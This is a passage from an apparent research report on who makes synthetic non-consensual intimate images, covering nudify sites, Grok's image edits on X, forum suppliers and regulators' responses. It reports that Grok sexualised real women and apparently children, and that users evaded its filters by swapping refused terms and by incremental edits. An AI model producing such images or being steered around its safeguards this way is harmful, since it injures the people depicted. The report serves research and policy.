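Friends could also stop it. *Doing gender* (Henry, Vowles and Beard, 2026), a study of offenders' online activity, recommends encouraging bystanders to interrupt the spread of images. Speaking up doesn't always work, at least when few people do it. In the OnlyFans case, two of the twenty members raised concerns, and the others carried on.

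### How many people find it acceptable

In April 2025 the consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 25% either felt neutral about viewing, sharing, making or selling a sexual deepfake of someone who had not consented, or considered it legally and morally acceptable.

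The figure combines approval with indifference, but the results for one scenario separate them. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a press release from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), describes a person who makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells the partner about it, and shares it with others after an argument. Of the respondents, 13% said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral.

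Yet 92% of the sample agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. Since at most 8% did not agree, at least 5% of all respondents must have believed both that such images are harmful and that this person should be free to share one. Some probably answered carelessly. The rest held the same two beliefs as many of the offenders Flynn and colleagues studied, without necessarily having offended.

Most respondents also thought that having a phone stolen was worse than being the victim of a sexual deepfake. Only 14% knew the current law on deepfakes, which was still changing. Parliament didn't make it an offence to create sexual deepfakes until that June.

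The people whom Henry, Beard and Given surveyed in three countries strongly condemned synthetic NCII overall, despite judging images for private use less harshly.

### Ordinary people or an unusual group?

Research offers some support for two views of offenders. One is that they are ordinary people who offend because the tools are easy to use and their friends tolerate it, in which case small obstacles and clear rules should deter many of them. The other is that they are unusually callous and may look for another way to make the images if one tool blocks them.

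Much of what offenders say makes them sound ordinary. Flynn and colleagues recruited offenders through a general research database. These offenders used tools that anyone could find, often acted on a whim or for a laugh, and had friends who approved. Few people in the eSafety study knew they were breaking the law. In Crest Advisory's survey, more than a fifth of respondents accepted, or felt neutral about, someone sharing an intimate deepfake of a partner after an argument.

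But few of those tolerant people seem to have made such deepfakes themselves. Only 5% of the Crest sample, about 85 people, had ever made a deepfake of any kind, including humorous and political ones. Of those, 34% had made a sexual one of someone they knew and 14% had made a sexual one of someone they didn't know. Together that is at most about 40 people, or 2.4% of the sample, and some of them may have had consent. Roughly ten times as many people tolerated the practice as had tried it, although the tools were easy to find online, so something besides tolerance and access must distinguish those who do it.

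Personality may partly explain why people make or share sexual images without consent. Psychologists measure psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, on a scale that gives everyone a score. Fido, Rao and Harper, in *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements of and proclivity*, found that people with higher scores judged making sexual deepfakes more leniently and were more willing to make and share them. *Dark triad traits, sex and social desirability as predictors* (2025), a study of UK university students, compared psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Only psychopathy independently predicted willingness to share real intimate images without consent.

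Hollett, a psychologist in Australia, studied whether personality or attitudes better predict men's willingness to make deepfake pornography. He gave 213 heterosexual men questionnaires on both, including one on rape myths (false beliefs that excuse sexual violence or blame its victims), and asked how likely they would be to make it in invented situations. According to Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation*, beliefs that excuse harm may matter more than personality. Similarly, in the Crest survey, people who found sexual deepfakes acceptable were more likely to hold misogynistic views, to watch pornography, and to be men under 45. Attitudes are easier to change than personalities, and Hollett thinks education could help even with manipulative or unempathetic people.

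These studies mostly measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation, which is weaker evidence than what they have done. A link with psychopathy also doesn't mean that most offenders are psychopathic. Suppose the tenth of adults with the highest psychopathy scores are three times as likely to offend as everyone else. They would make up 3 × 10 / (3 × 10 + 90), or 25%, of offenders. Fido suggested in PsyPost's *Taylor Swift deepfakes psychology reveals links to psychopathy and lower cognitive ability* that further research might make it possible to predict who will offend and to intervene. In this example, a programme aimed at high scorers would miss 75% of offenders.

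The answer also depends on whether one counts people or images. The NPCC mentions one creator who has posted more than 1,800 videos. Desroches and colleagues ask whether a small group might be making and viewing a large share of all sexual deepfakes, and nobody has settled that. The evidence so far most plausibly suggests that most offenders are fairly ordinary people who make a few images, while a much smaller and more committed group could account for a large part of the total. The seven out of ten who had also abused real images are a reason not to assume that "ordinary" offenders are harmless or offend only once.

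### Where each kind of offender might stop

Some of the people Mortreux and colleagues interviewed had stopped. One had collected nudes of girls from his state on an anonymous image forum while at school. He had heard that keeping such pictures as an adult could get him arrested, and after leaving school he felt guilty, told his girlfriend and deleted them. The man who had sent the video of his wife had been drinking, and thought he might not have done it sober. Others expected to continue even after learning it was illegal.

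Nobody in these studies described giving up because a tool had refused, but this isn't evidence that refusals fail. The researchers looked for people who had made or shared images, so they would have missed anyone who lost interest after a refusal. For the same reason, the last column of the table is nearly all inference. Unmarked cells come from the interviews or the Reddit posts. The table adds private sexual use to Flynn and colleagues' four motives.

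| Motive | Usual target | Usual audience | Where the person might stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Someone the extorter has recently met online | The victim, then the victim's friends if no money comes | When payment is hard to collect (inference) |
| Curiosity | Anyone whose photo is at hand (inference) | At first nobody, later friends (inference) | At the first refusal, fee or long wait (inference) |
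| Causing harm | A partner, an ex, or someone who turned the offender down | The victim's family, colleagues and other contacts | During a delay long enough for anger to cool (inference) |
| Approval from friends | Male friends, or women the group knows | A private group chat | When several friends object (inference) |
| Private sexual use | Female friends and acquaintances, sometimes a partner | Nobody | When the tool refuses (inference), or when guilt sets in (one Reddit account) |

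## The tools ordinary offenders use

How soon a casual offender gives up depends partly on how much work the tool leaves them to do. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the making of synthetic NCII into four steps: getting a tool, getting a photo of the target, generating the image and distributing it. Each step once took effort, but nudify tools made the first three easy, and in December 2025 a chatbot built into a social network combined all four.

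### What each step used to cost

Getting a tool used to be the hardest part of making a sexual image of someone without consent. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes how people wrote their own code, searched Reddit for model files or paid somebody on a forum. On MrDeepFakes, a forum that closed in 2025, sellers charged an average of $87.50 for a video. The same article puts the average cost on nudify websites at $0.64, usually for a still image. Comparing a video with a still overstates the fall in price, but a still is enough for most of the uses that offenders describe.

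Early tools needed extensive footage of the victim, which made celebrities the convenient targets. That changed in 2023, when general-purpose models made a single photo enough, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one person's likeness takes as few as 20 photos, but casual offenders don't need to fine-tune. Some nudify sites even offer to fetch the photos from Instagram.

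Generating the image used to take expertise too, and Ding and colleagues note that early face-swapping models gave uneven results. Some nudify sites now produce an image in about 15 seconds.

Distribution has changed least, since sending a picture to a friend was already free. It is still a separate decision, because nobody else sees the image a nudify site produces unless the user chooses to share it, as many do. ISD's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) analysed online requests for such images and found that people commonly posted them in public to humiliate the woman and to attract other users. Public posts can also spread fast. In January 2024, one post of AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift got more than 45 million views on X within 17 hours.

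### Nudify tools as products

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudify websites in July 2024. The researchers found the sites through campaign groups' lists and "top nudifying apps" articles on Google, so a curious person could have found many of the same ones. They went through each site as a new customer would, but for ethical reasons they uploaded no photos of people. The study therefore shows what the sites advertised, which some may not have delivered.

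Eighteen of the 20 sites offered automatic undressing. Of the other two, one put the target's face on someone else's naked body, and one had a human "expert" edit the image for $20 a picture. Nine sites could also place the target in a sexual scene, and five could change the clothes to lingerie or a bikini. Some sites let the user pick the sexual act from a menu instead of writing a prompt.

At the cheapest paid tier, an image cost $0.31 on average, and prices ranged from $0.06 to $1. This average is about half the $0.64 in the team's magazine article, but both figures understate what the first image often cost, because many sites sold subscriptions. The four sites with a single all-inclusive price charged about $16 a month, even if the user wanted only one picture of one classmate. Eight sites gave away a nude image, but blurred it or stamped it with a large watermark to get the user to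 pay.

Payment may be the most serious remaining obstacle. Seventeen sites accepted cryptocurrency, and five of those accepted nothing else, which would probably stop many 14-year-olds. But eight sites accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards.

None of the 20 sites verified that the person in the photo had consented. Ten said consent was required, but three of those said so only in their terms of service. Six never asked whether the user was an adult. Four required no login, and twelve let people sign in with a Google account. The researchers could open an account on 17 sites, but only one of those let them delete it.

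In *There Are No Limits!* (2025), Kaylee Williams studied a larger set of 29 apps, chosen from 101 candidates. She excluded apps whose rules did not require users and subjects to be adults (Bernard, *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*, 2025). Her sample therefore leaves out some of the most careless suppliers, but 26 of the 29 apps still had a free trial or free tier. Six sold single images or small bundles, which suits someone who wants to try an app once.

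Both studies found products built for men who want pictures of women. Nineteen of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied specialised in women. Only 12 of the 29 apps Williams studied could make sexual images of men, and one of those listed the feature under "gay section". The rest gave a man in a photo a woman's body.

The marketing also helps explain why so many offenders think this is harmless. One site that Gibson and colleagues describe was aimed at people who "don't dare talk to the person you love". Another boasted of 100,000 daily users, which makes visitors feel that many others are doing the same thing. Williams found that apps advertised sexual fantasy, but also "creative expression and storytelling" and the chance to join a community of creators. A user who wants an excuse can find one in this marketing. About two-thirds of the apps in her study gave discounts or credits for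 recruiting others, so a boy who shows his friends how he did it may earn free images.

Almost all of the apps Williams studied had a privacy policy, typically with a promise to delete images soon or store them only for a limited time. Nearly half had a procedure for taking content down, but a victim could use it only if she knew which of the many apps had made the picture.

### General-purpose assistants

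Some people use an AI assistant they already have instead of a nudify site. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's reporting that people had used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. These pictures are milder than what nudify sites sell, but they still fall within broad definitions of an intimate image, and a nudity filter would not block them.

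More serious material has come from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

Cases like these show what was possible but give almost no indication of how often it happens. Conversations with an assistant are private, so outsiders can't sample them. Grok's account on X was an exception because it replied in public.

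### A generator inside a social network

xAI also owns X, and Grok has been part of the network since December 2024. A user can mention Grok's account in a thread and get a reply there that everyone can read. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people.

Grok removed nearly every step between having an idea and publishing an image. The tool was in an app people already had open, and the photo was often already in the thread. The user wrote a line of text, and Grok posted the result. The Guardian described users who replied to women's selfies by asking Grok to remove the women's outer clothing. The image then appeared under the woman's own post, where her friends and followers were likely to see it.

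| Step | Before nudify tools | On a nudify site | With Grok on X, early January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a tool | Learn the software, or pay about $87.50 for a video | Find a site and usually pay | Already in the app, free |
| Get a photo | Extensive footage | One photo | Often already in the thread |
| Generate | Expertise, uneven results | A few clicks, in private | One line of text, in public |
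| Distribute | Post or send it separately | Post or send it separately | Automatic |

Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

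The most quoted estimate of how many of these images were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, this gives about three million sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute.

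With a sample of 20,000 images, chance could shift the estimate of three million by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of that range, not its lower end.

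The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more than sampling error does. The CCDH counted an image if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's bikini picture would qualify. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that the CCDH also did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number that were synthetic NCII must be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

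Two other counts suggest that the order of magnitude is right. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the full set, or 1.8 million images, were sexualised images of women. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them, of whom 81% appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages gives 43%, close to Conger and colleagues' minimum of 41%.

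For comparison, MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Most of those videos were probably far more explicit than a bikini edit, so the two totals don't measure the same harm.

### What X and the regulators did

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

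In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described explicit images still on the Grok platform. Reuters found that Grok would sexualise people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026).

According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, several countries banned Grok in January, and Britain, India, Malaysia, the US and France opened investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected people from it, as the Online Safety Act requires. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to illegal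 content and the handling of complaints, after X tightened its age checks for pornography. Ofcom said it was now deciding whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before making a final one.

The British case depends on Grok being attached to a social network. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornographic material. Many chatbots are partly or wholly outside the Act.

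The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision at the start of December 2026, the week a separate EU ban on nudify tools took effect.

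Victims have also gone to court. In July, Jess Asato, a British MP, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

### Grok after the January limits

Fontana and colleagues studied how people used Grok once the limits were in place. X refused their request for data, so they set up ten accounts that checked Grok's public replies at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041 of those.

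An AI model read each of these conversations, compared the images before and after, and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for synthetic NCII and got it. A researcher then checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

The gap between this 3% and the CCDH's 65% doesn't show that the January limits worked. The CCDH counted any sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which someone explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person. They also note that they have no data from before the limits. They did find confirmed cases throughout the five weeks, so the limits did not end the practice.

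The true rate in their sample could be somewhat higher than 3%. Nobody read the 47,398 conversations that the model did not flag, apart from a test batch of 100. If 1% of these were cases the model missed, there would be another 474, and the rate would be 4%.

Most requests concerned clothes. About 60% were for something more revealing, 54% for a sexualised outfit and 42% for the removal of clothing or more nudity, with many requests in several categories. A fifth were for a different pose or camera angle. Some users supplied a second picture, of a costume, and asked Grok to put it on the person in the first. The text of such a request can look harmless, so a filter would need to consider both pictures to detect what the user wanted.

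Fontana and colleagues describe incremental editing, in which an ordinary photo becomes sexual through a series of small changes. Three-quarters of the conversations contained at least two kinds of change. But a single request to open someone's shirt could count both as removing clothing and as making the outfit more revealing, so the figure doesn't show that three-quarters of users made more than one request.

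Most conversations (86%) had one target, and 81% of all targets appeared to be women. Content creators made up 25% of targets, celebrities 24% and private individuals 23%. The last figure is unreliable because the AI model that sorted people into these groups was right only 52% of the time. Fontana and colleagues think the true share of private individuals may be higher, since the model probably put some of them in other groups. It could equally have misclassified other people as private individuals. An AI model that sees only a selfie and a short profile can't easily tell an influencer from a student, and human annotators also disagreed about this.

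The sample also leaves out private use, such as someone using Grok's app to undress a colleague, and images deleted before the researchers' software collected them. People who sexualise others publicly under their own account name may prefer famous targets. If so, private individuals would be a larger share of targets on nudify sites than on X.

### Skill, persistence and default settings

The nearest thing to skill in these cases was knowing how to word a request, which people learned from each other. The Guardian's article covers a Dublin doctoral student's study of about 500 posts, in which users coached one another on prompts. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents in which users got round Grok's safeguards by replacing the terms it refused with others. Because a person can beat a filter by copying a phrase from somebody else's post, it is hard to sort offenders by what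 they can do alone.

Users differed far more in persistence than in skill. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had asked Grok for an image. Of these users, 669 had one case each. The other 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active alone accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each. This looks consistent with the interviews and police figures, which suggested that many people try it and a few do it constantly.

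There are probably fewer one-time users than there seem to be, however, because the researchers saw only some of Grok's conversations. If they saw one in ten, about a third of the people who had made ten such images would not appear in the sample, and six in ten of those who did appear would appear only once. Some of the 669 must be repeat offenders whose other images the researchers missed.

These 839 people were also willing to generate the images in public, and presumably nearly all of them were paying, since X had restricted image generation by Grok's account to subscribers in January. Anyone deterred by the fee or the exposure had dropped out before the study began, so the sample is a poor guide to how casual offenders respond to friction.

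The surge in Grok images at New Year is a better guide to ordinary offenders. Nudify tools had been around since 2019, and anyone who badly wanted one could have found it. But daily output from Grok's account rose fourteenfold after Musk's post, and a large share of the new images were sexualised pictures of women. Some of the users making them had surely visited nudify sites before. Many others probably had not, and made the images because the feature was switched on, free, and widely used around them. That fits the casual offender who does what the default settings allow.

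The fall after 8 January supports the same conclusion, but the evidence has a large gap. Conger and colleagues counted images on X, and nobody has measured how many users opened the Grok app instead, where the old settings still applied.

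## The people who build, teach and sell the tools

Casual offenders need almost no skill because other people have already done the skilled work. Somebody trained an image model, somebody else adapted it to produce nudes, and others built a website around it and posted the link where curious people would see it. Many of these tool suppliers also make synthetic NCII themselves, but what they pass on probably does more harm than their own images.

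### Two forums and six roles

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of who does what, covering two websites from 9 June to 21 November 2025. On 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously, the researchers collected 282,154 comments from one long-running discussion devoted to making synthetic NCII. On Reddit, they collected 78,308 posts and comments from six forums about sexual AI content. They analysed the text without looking at any images.

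Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, and software trained on those labels sorted the rest. The researchers identified six roles, and one comment could fall under several. Creators post images and answer requests for them. Educators share tools and guides and help people who get stuck. Requesters ask for images or tools, and promoters advertise nudify products. Socialisers chat and react, and veterans are long-standing members who talk about the community.

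Creators accounted for 29% of the 4chan comments and educators for 1.3%. The software was good at identifying tools, which usually have distinctive names, but worse at identifying what a commenter was doing. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 0.92 for tools, 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions.

Three-quarters of the requests for tools on 4chan were for things people need to run a model themselves. About 90% of reactions to a shared LoRA adapter were positive, while 30% of reactions to links to commercial nudify products were negative. On Reddit, the researchers found links to 54 commercial nudify apps. A beginner is therefore more likely to find a finished product on Reddit, and files and instructions on 4chan.

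### Asking someone else to make the images

People who can't make an image can ask or pay somebody who can. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined the site in late 2023, before it closed, and found 830 public requests for paid videos. Over 90% of the 707 buyers had posted only one request, though some may have gone back to the same seller privately.

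The average price of $87.50 is uncertain because most haggling was private and only 58 posts named a price. The lowest price was $1 for a one-minute video. The highest, $1,500, was a moderator's guess at what a film-effects professional would charge for a scene too difficult for AI. Moderators warned buyers that anyone charging $10 to $50 would do poor work, though some moderators were selling videos themselves.

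About 228 users had answered requests, and the site had verified 55 of them as people who made their own videos. A group of 10 to 15 sellers wrote a large share of the replies, and one answered 531 requests, often with a stock message. Sellers wanted money, but they also gained status on the site. Members described good creators as artists, and in 7% of the requests that Han and colleagues read closely, the buyer presented the video as a contribution to the community.

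The site's rules allowed only celebrity targets, but buyers said in eight of the 263 sampled requests that the target was not a celebrity. One buyer wanted a video of someone described as the buyer's partner, and later thanked the seller for making it from a few photos and delivering it within a week.

People on 4chan mostly ask for images for free. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covers a different part of the site, a board for adult requests, over 41 days in early 2026. Software identified 16,876 requests there and classed three-quarters of the targets as non-celebrities. The paper infers that users mostly target people in their own social circles, but the data don't establish this, because an influencer with 9,000 followers whom the requester has never met would also count as a non-celebrity.

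For 23% of requests, the same thread contained a matching AI-generated sexual image. Medeiros and colleagues found a much lower success rate on their part of 4chan, at 62 of 17,702 image requests, or 0.4%. They counted only direct replies as successes, so they would have missed images posted elsewhere in the thread. The 23% comes from matching faces or names across the whole thread, which could include images of a celebrity posted for another reason. Both studies suggest that most people who ask get nothing, and these people can then give up, learn to make the images themselves or use an app.

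The board for adult requests also had 61 active providers, meaning users who posted under a name and shared at least five AI-generated sexual images or videos. Together they posted 4,981 of the 24,105 items in the study (21%), and the busiest posted 780. More than 90% of all posts on the board were anonymous, so there may be many more people who shared as much, though some anonymous posts may come from the same 61.

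These providers also increase demand. They started all five of the threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the busiest provider opened a new thread. One provider accepted only requests for images of ordinary people, and another favoured requesters who gave the woman's name and explained how they knew her. A name makes the image more harmful because strangers can then connect it to a real person.

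Even so, the 61 providers' total of 4,981 items in 41 days is small compared with what a popular tool can produce. The nudify site that claimed 100,000 daily users would match it in five days even if it had only 1,000 daily users, each making one image a day.

### Teaching beginners

Seventeen of the 61 providers also gave technical advice on topics such as hardware and adapter training. In the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues followed, members linked to the same guides in each new thread, so newcomers would find them at once. When one person asked how to make such images of people they knew, another told them to follow the guide with photos of the girl they wanted, and said they had done this themselves for every girl they knew.

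Medeiros and colleagues tried to measure how much this teaching matters. They could follow only the 391 people who used a name. Of those, 172 posted AI-generated images at some point, and 71 of the 172 had started in another role, nearly always by chatting. The researchers counted these 71 as people who had become creators. Before posting their first image, 40 of the 71 (56.3%) had exchanged posts with an educator.

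This is some of the only direct evidence on how offenders acquire skill, but it can't show that educators turned 40 people into creators. Named users wrote 4% of the comments. People who choose a name on a site that doesn't require one may be keener than other users, and may talk more to everyone, including educators.

The figure also needs to be compared with the 219 named users who never posted an image. If 56% of them had also talked to an educator, contact with an educator would not help predict who becomes a creator. And someone who has already decided to make these images will naturally ask for help, so the decision may come before the contact.

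The figure could also be too low. Someone can read a guide without replying to anyone, which would leave the researchers with no record that an educator had helped. With only 71 people in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 68%. Medeiros and colleagues say 56.3% may be a lower bound because some users were already creators before the study began. That mainly means the study missed some people who became creators, and it doesn't show whether they were more or less likely to have had help.

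The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) misreports the study's result by giving 56.3% as the share of educators who helped less experienced users advance. The study didn't measure how many educators succeeded in teaching anyone.

The other evidence on educators is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Two-thirds of the 4chan comments that shared a tool got some response, compared with 42% of requests for images. Han and colleagues analysed 1,229 posts from 25 guides and help threads on MrDeepFakes. Members discussed recent academic papers, so people who would never have read them could still use the results. They also recommended free software and free cloud computing, and explained how to get round protections that developers had built into their tools.

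### Files that reproduce one person's likeness

Medeiros and colleagues found that the 4chan guides also linked to 156 ready-made LoRA adapters for making images of 141 celebrities, all of them women. With one of these, a user doesn't need to collect photos or train anything.

Far more such files have been openly available. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times in about two years. Four in five of the models were LoRA adapters.

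The researchers also hand-labelled about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. Of these, 96% depicted women. The 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai were mainly of actors and musicians, but the wider set included a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

One video tutorial advertised that training an adapter could take as little as 15 minutes on a computer with a powerful graphics card. About 20 photos of a person are enough, and many teenagers have posted that many of themselves.

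Not all these models were for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". These tags probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai prohibited showing real people in sexual contexts, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. Users can also combine an adapter trained on someone's face with a model that makes nudes, whatever the adapter's maker intended. But some of the 15 million downloads must have led to harmless pictures, or to no pictures at all.

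Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the celebrity models. Half had uploaded one model each, and one had uploaded 975. The models averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader, and no seller on MrDeepFakes could have served that many buyers one video at a time.

Few of the uploaders can have shared their models for money, at least on Civitai itself. Tips for all the models totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model.

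Civitai also let users offer a reward, called a bounty, for something they couldn't make. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. The average payment was $5 to $6. About 62% asked for a LoRA adapter, which the buyer can use to make as many images as they like, and 30% asked for finished images.

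Buyers requested the likeness of a real person in 323 of the bounties, and in 289 of these the person was a woman. Only 24 of the 323 were explicit, which is probably an undercount because the software looking for real people in the most explicit bounties read only the text and not the example pictures. The other 299 could still have led to harm, since a buyer could request an ordinary likeness and add the sexual content later. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, the poster replied that the woman in the example pictures was their wife. Nobody could check whether this was true or whether she had agreed.

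### Customers who advertise

Williams found that many nudify apps give users credits for recruiting others. Of the 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned such an app, two-thirds shared a referral link. Medeiros and colleagues found that one post about a Telegram bot drew more than 380 replies containing referral links, some apparently from automated accounts. In another thread, users offered to click each other's links so that everyone would get credits.

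The average promoter posted referral links only two or three times, so most were hardly professional marketers. Many were probably users who wanted more free images. A casual offender who posts a link becomes a small-scale supplier of the tool without learning any new skills. Only one of the 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned an app contained the word "consent".

People seem to have recommended the most mentioned app mainly for its rewards. In October 2025 the app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits, and mentions of it then fell sharply. Most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. Some of the people who had recommended the app moved on to advertise others.

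Others may be motivated by money. Gibson and colleagues' magazine article for USENIX, an association for computing research, reports that most of the nudify platforms they studied had affiliate schemes, which paid commissions of up to 50%. Some also let other people connect a new website to the platform's software. The owner of such a site could supply the tool to thousands of customers while knowing very little about AI.

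Freelancers sell related services on ordinary marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, 2026) identified 593 listings for sexual AI content on Fiverr, a large freelancing site that prohibits such content. About a fifth of the listings offered to train a custom model, and 83% advertised features that could be used on a real person, such as face swaps.

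Those figures show what the sellers could do, which may not be what they usually did. Many offered to create an invented "AI influencer" for a subscription site, and images of an invented person aren't synthetic NCII. Only 1.4% of the listings required photos of a real person, and that person might have been the customer.

Three-quarters of these sellers had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28% of sellers in its ordinary AI categories. The trade may be growing fast, but Fiverr may also have removed older listings that broke its rules, which would make the trade look newer than it is.

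### From a research release to a paid app

Short sexual videos made from a single photo are an example of a capability reaching people who couldn't have built it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes two-thirds of the videos on the 4chan board to Wan, an open-weight video model. The attribution comes from detection software, so the exact share is uncertain.

Wan's developers reported that they had filtered inappropriate material out of its training data. Others could still retrain the model to produce sexual scenes and share the retrained version. Deleting that version from one website often leaves copies on others.

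A 4chan user also shared a guide to running Wan on a home computer, with ways to cut the time per clip from 50 minutes to five. The guide wasn't about sexual content, and its writer may never have imagined this use. The same is true of many of the researchers and programmers whose work ends up in these tools.

A provider with a suitable computer could then offer a service to people without one. In one 4chan thread, the provider asked each requester to post a picture and choose from a menu of three sexual scenes. Requesters didn't need any software or have to write a prompt. Some providers used their free videos as samples and left contact details for people willing to pay for more.

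An app automates what this provider did by hand, so no human has to read the request. The study found links to ready-made apps on the same board but did not establish which models they run on, so it is only a guess that some use Wan. The path from open code to apps is better documented for older tools. Ding and Suresh describe how openly available code for swapping faces and undressing people came to support nearly 200 nudify programs.

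Each step takes less skill than the one before. Training a video model from scratch takes a well-funded team, adapting one takes some technical knowledge, and following a guide takes patience and a good computer. Most offenders come in at the last step, where they need only a photo and perhaps a way to pay.

### How suppliers compare with casual offenders

The numbers in the table come from different sites and years, so they can't be added together. They are also more often counts of accounts than of people.

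| Group | Skill | Number | Likely motives | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual offenders | Almost none | Most of perhaps 1 to 11 million adult offenders in Australia, the UK and the US | Curiosity, jokes, friends' approval, revenge, sexual use | Often only to the victim or friends, sometimes to nobody |
| People who share adapters | Moderate | 2,804 accounts on Civitai by the end of 2024 | Recognition, personal use, small tips | Public page and username |
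| Educators | Moderate to high | Unknown, but they wrote 3,659 comments in one 4chan discussion | Status, helping fellow enthusiasts | Public posts, 90% of them anonymous |
| People who make images or videos for others | Moderate to high | About 228 on MrDeepFakes, and at least 61 on a 4chan board | Money, reputation | Public samples, private deals |
| Promoters | None | 1,021 Reddit users in 165 days | Free credits, commission | Public links, often from short-lived activity |
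| App operators | Varies | Unknown, but 54 apps had links on Reddit | Money | Public website, but the owner may be hidden |

Studies have counted hundreds or low thousands of suppliers, even on large sites, while the lowest estimate for offenders is about a million. These studies must have missed many suppliers, especially those in private groups or working in languages other than English. But tool suppliers would still be a small minority if their true number were 50 times higher.

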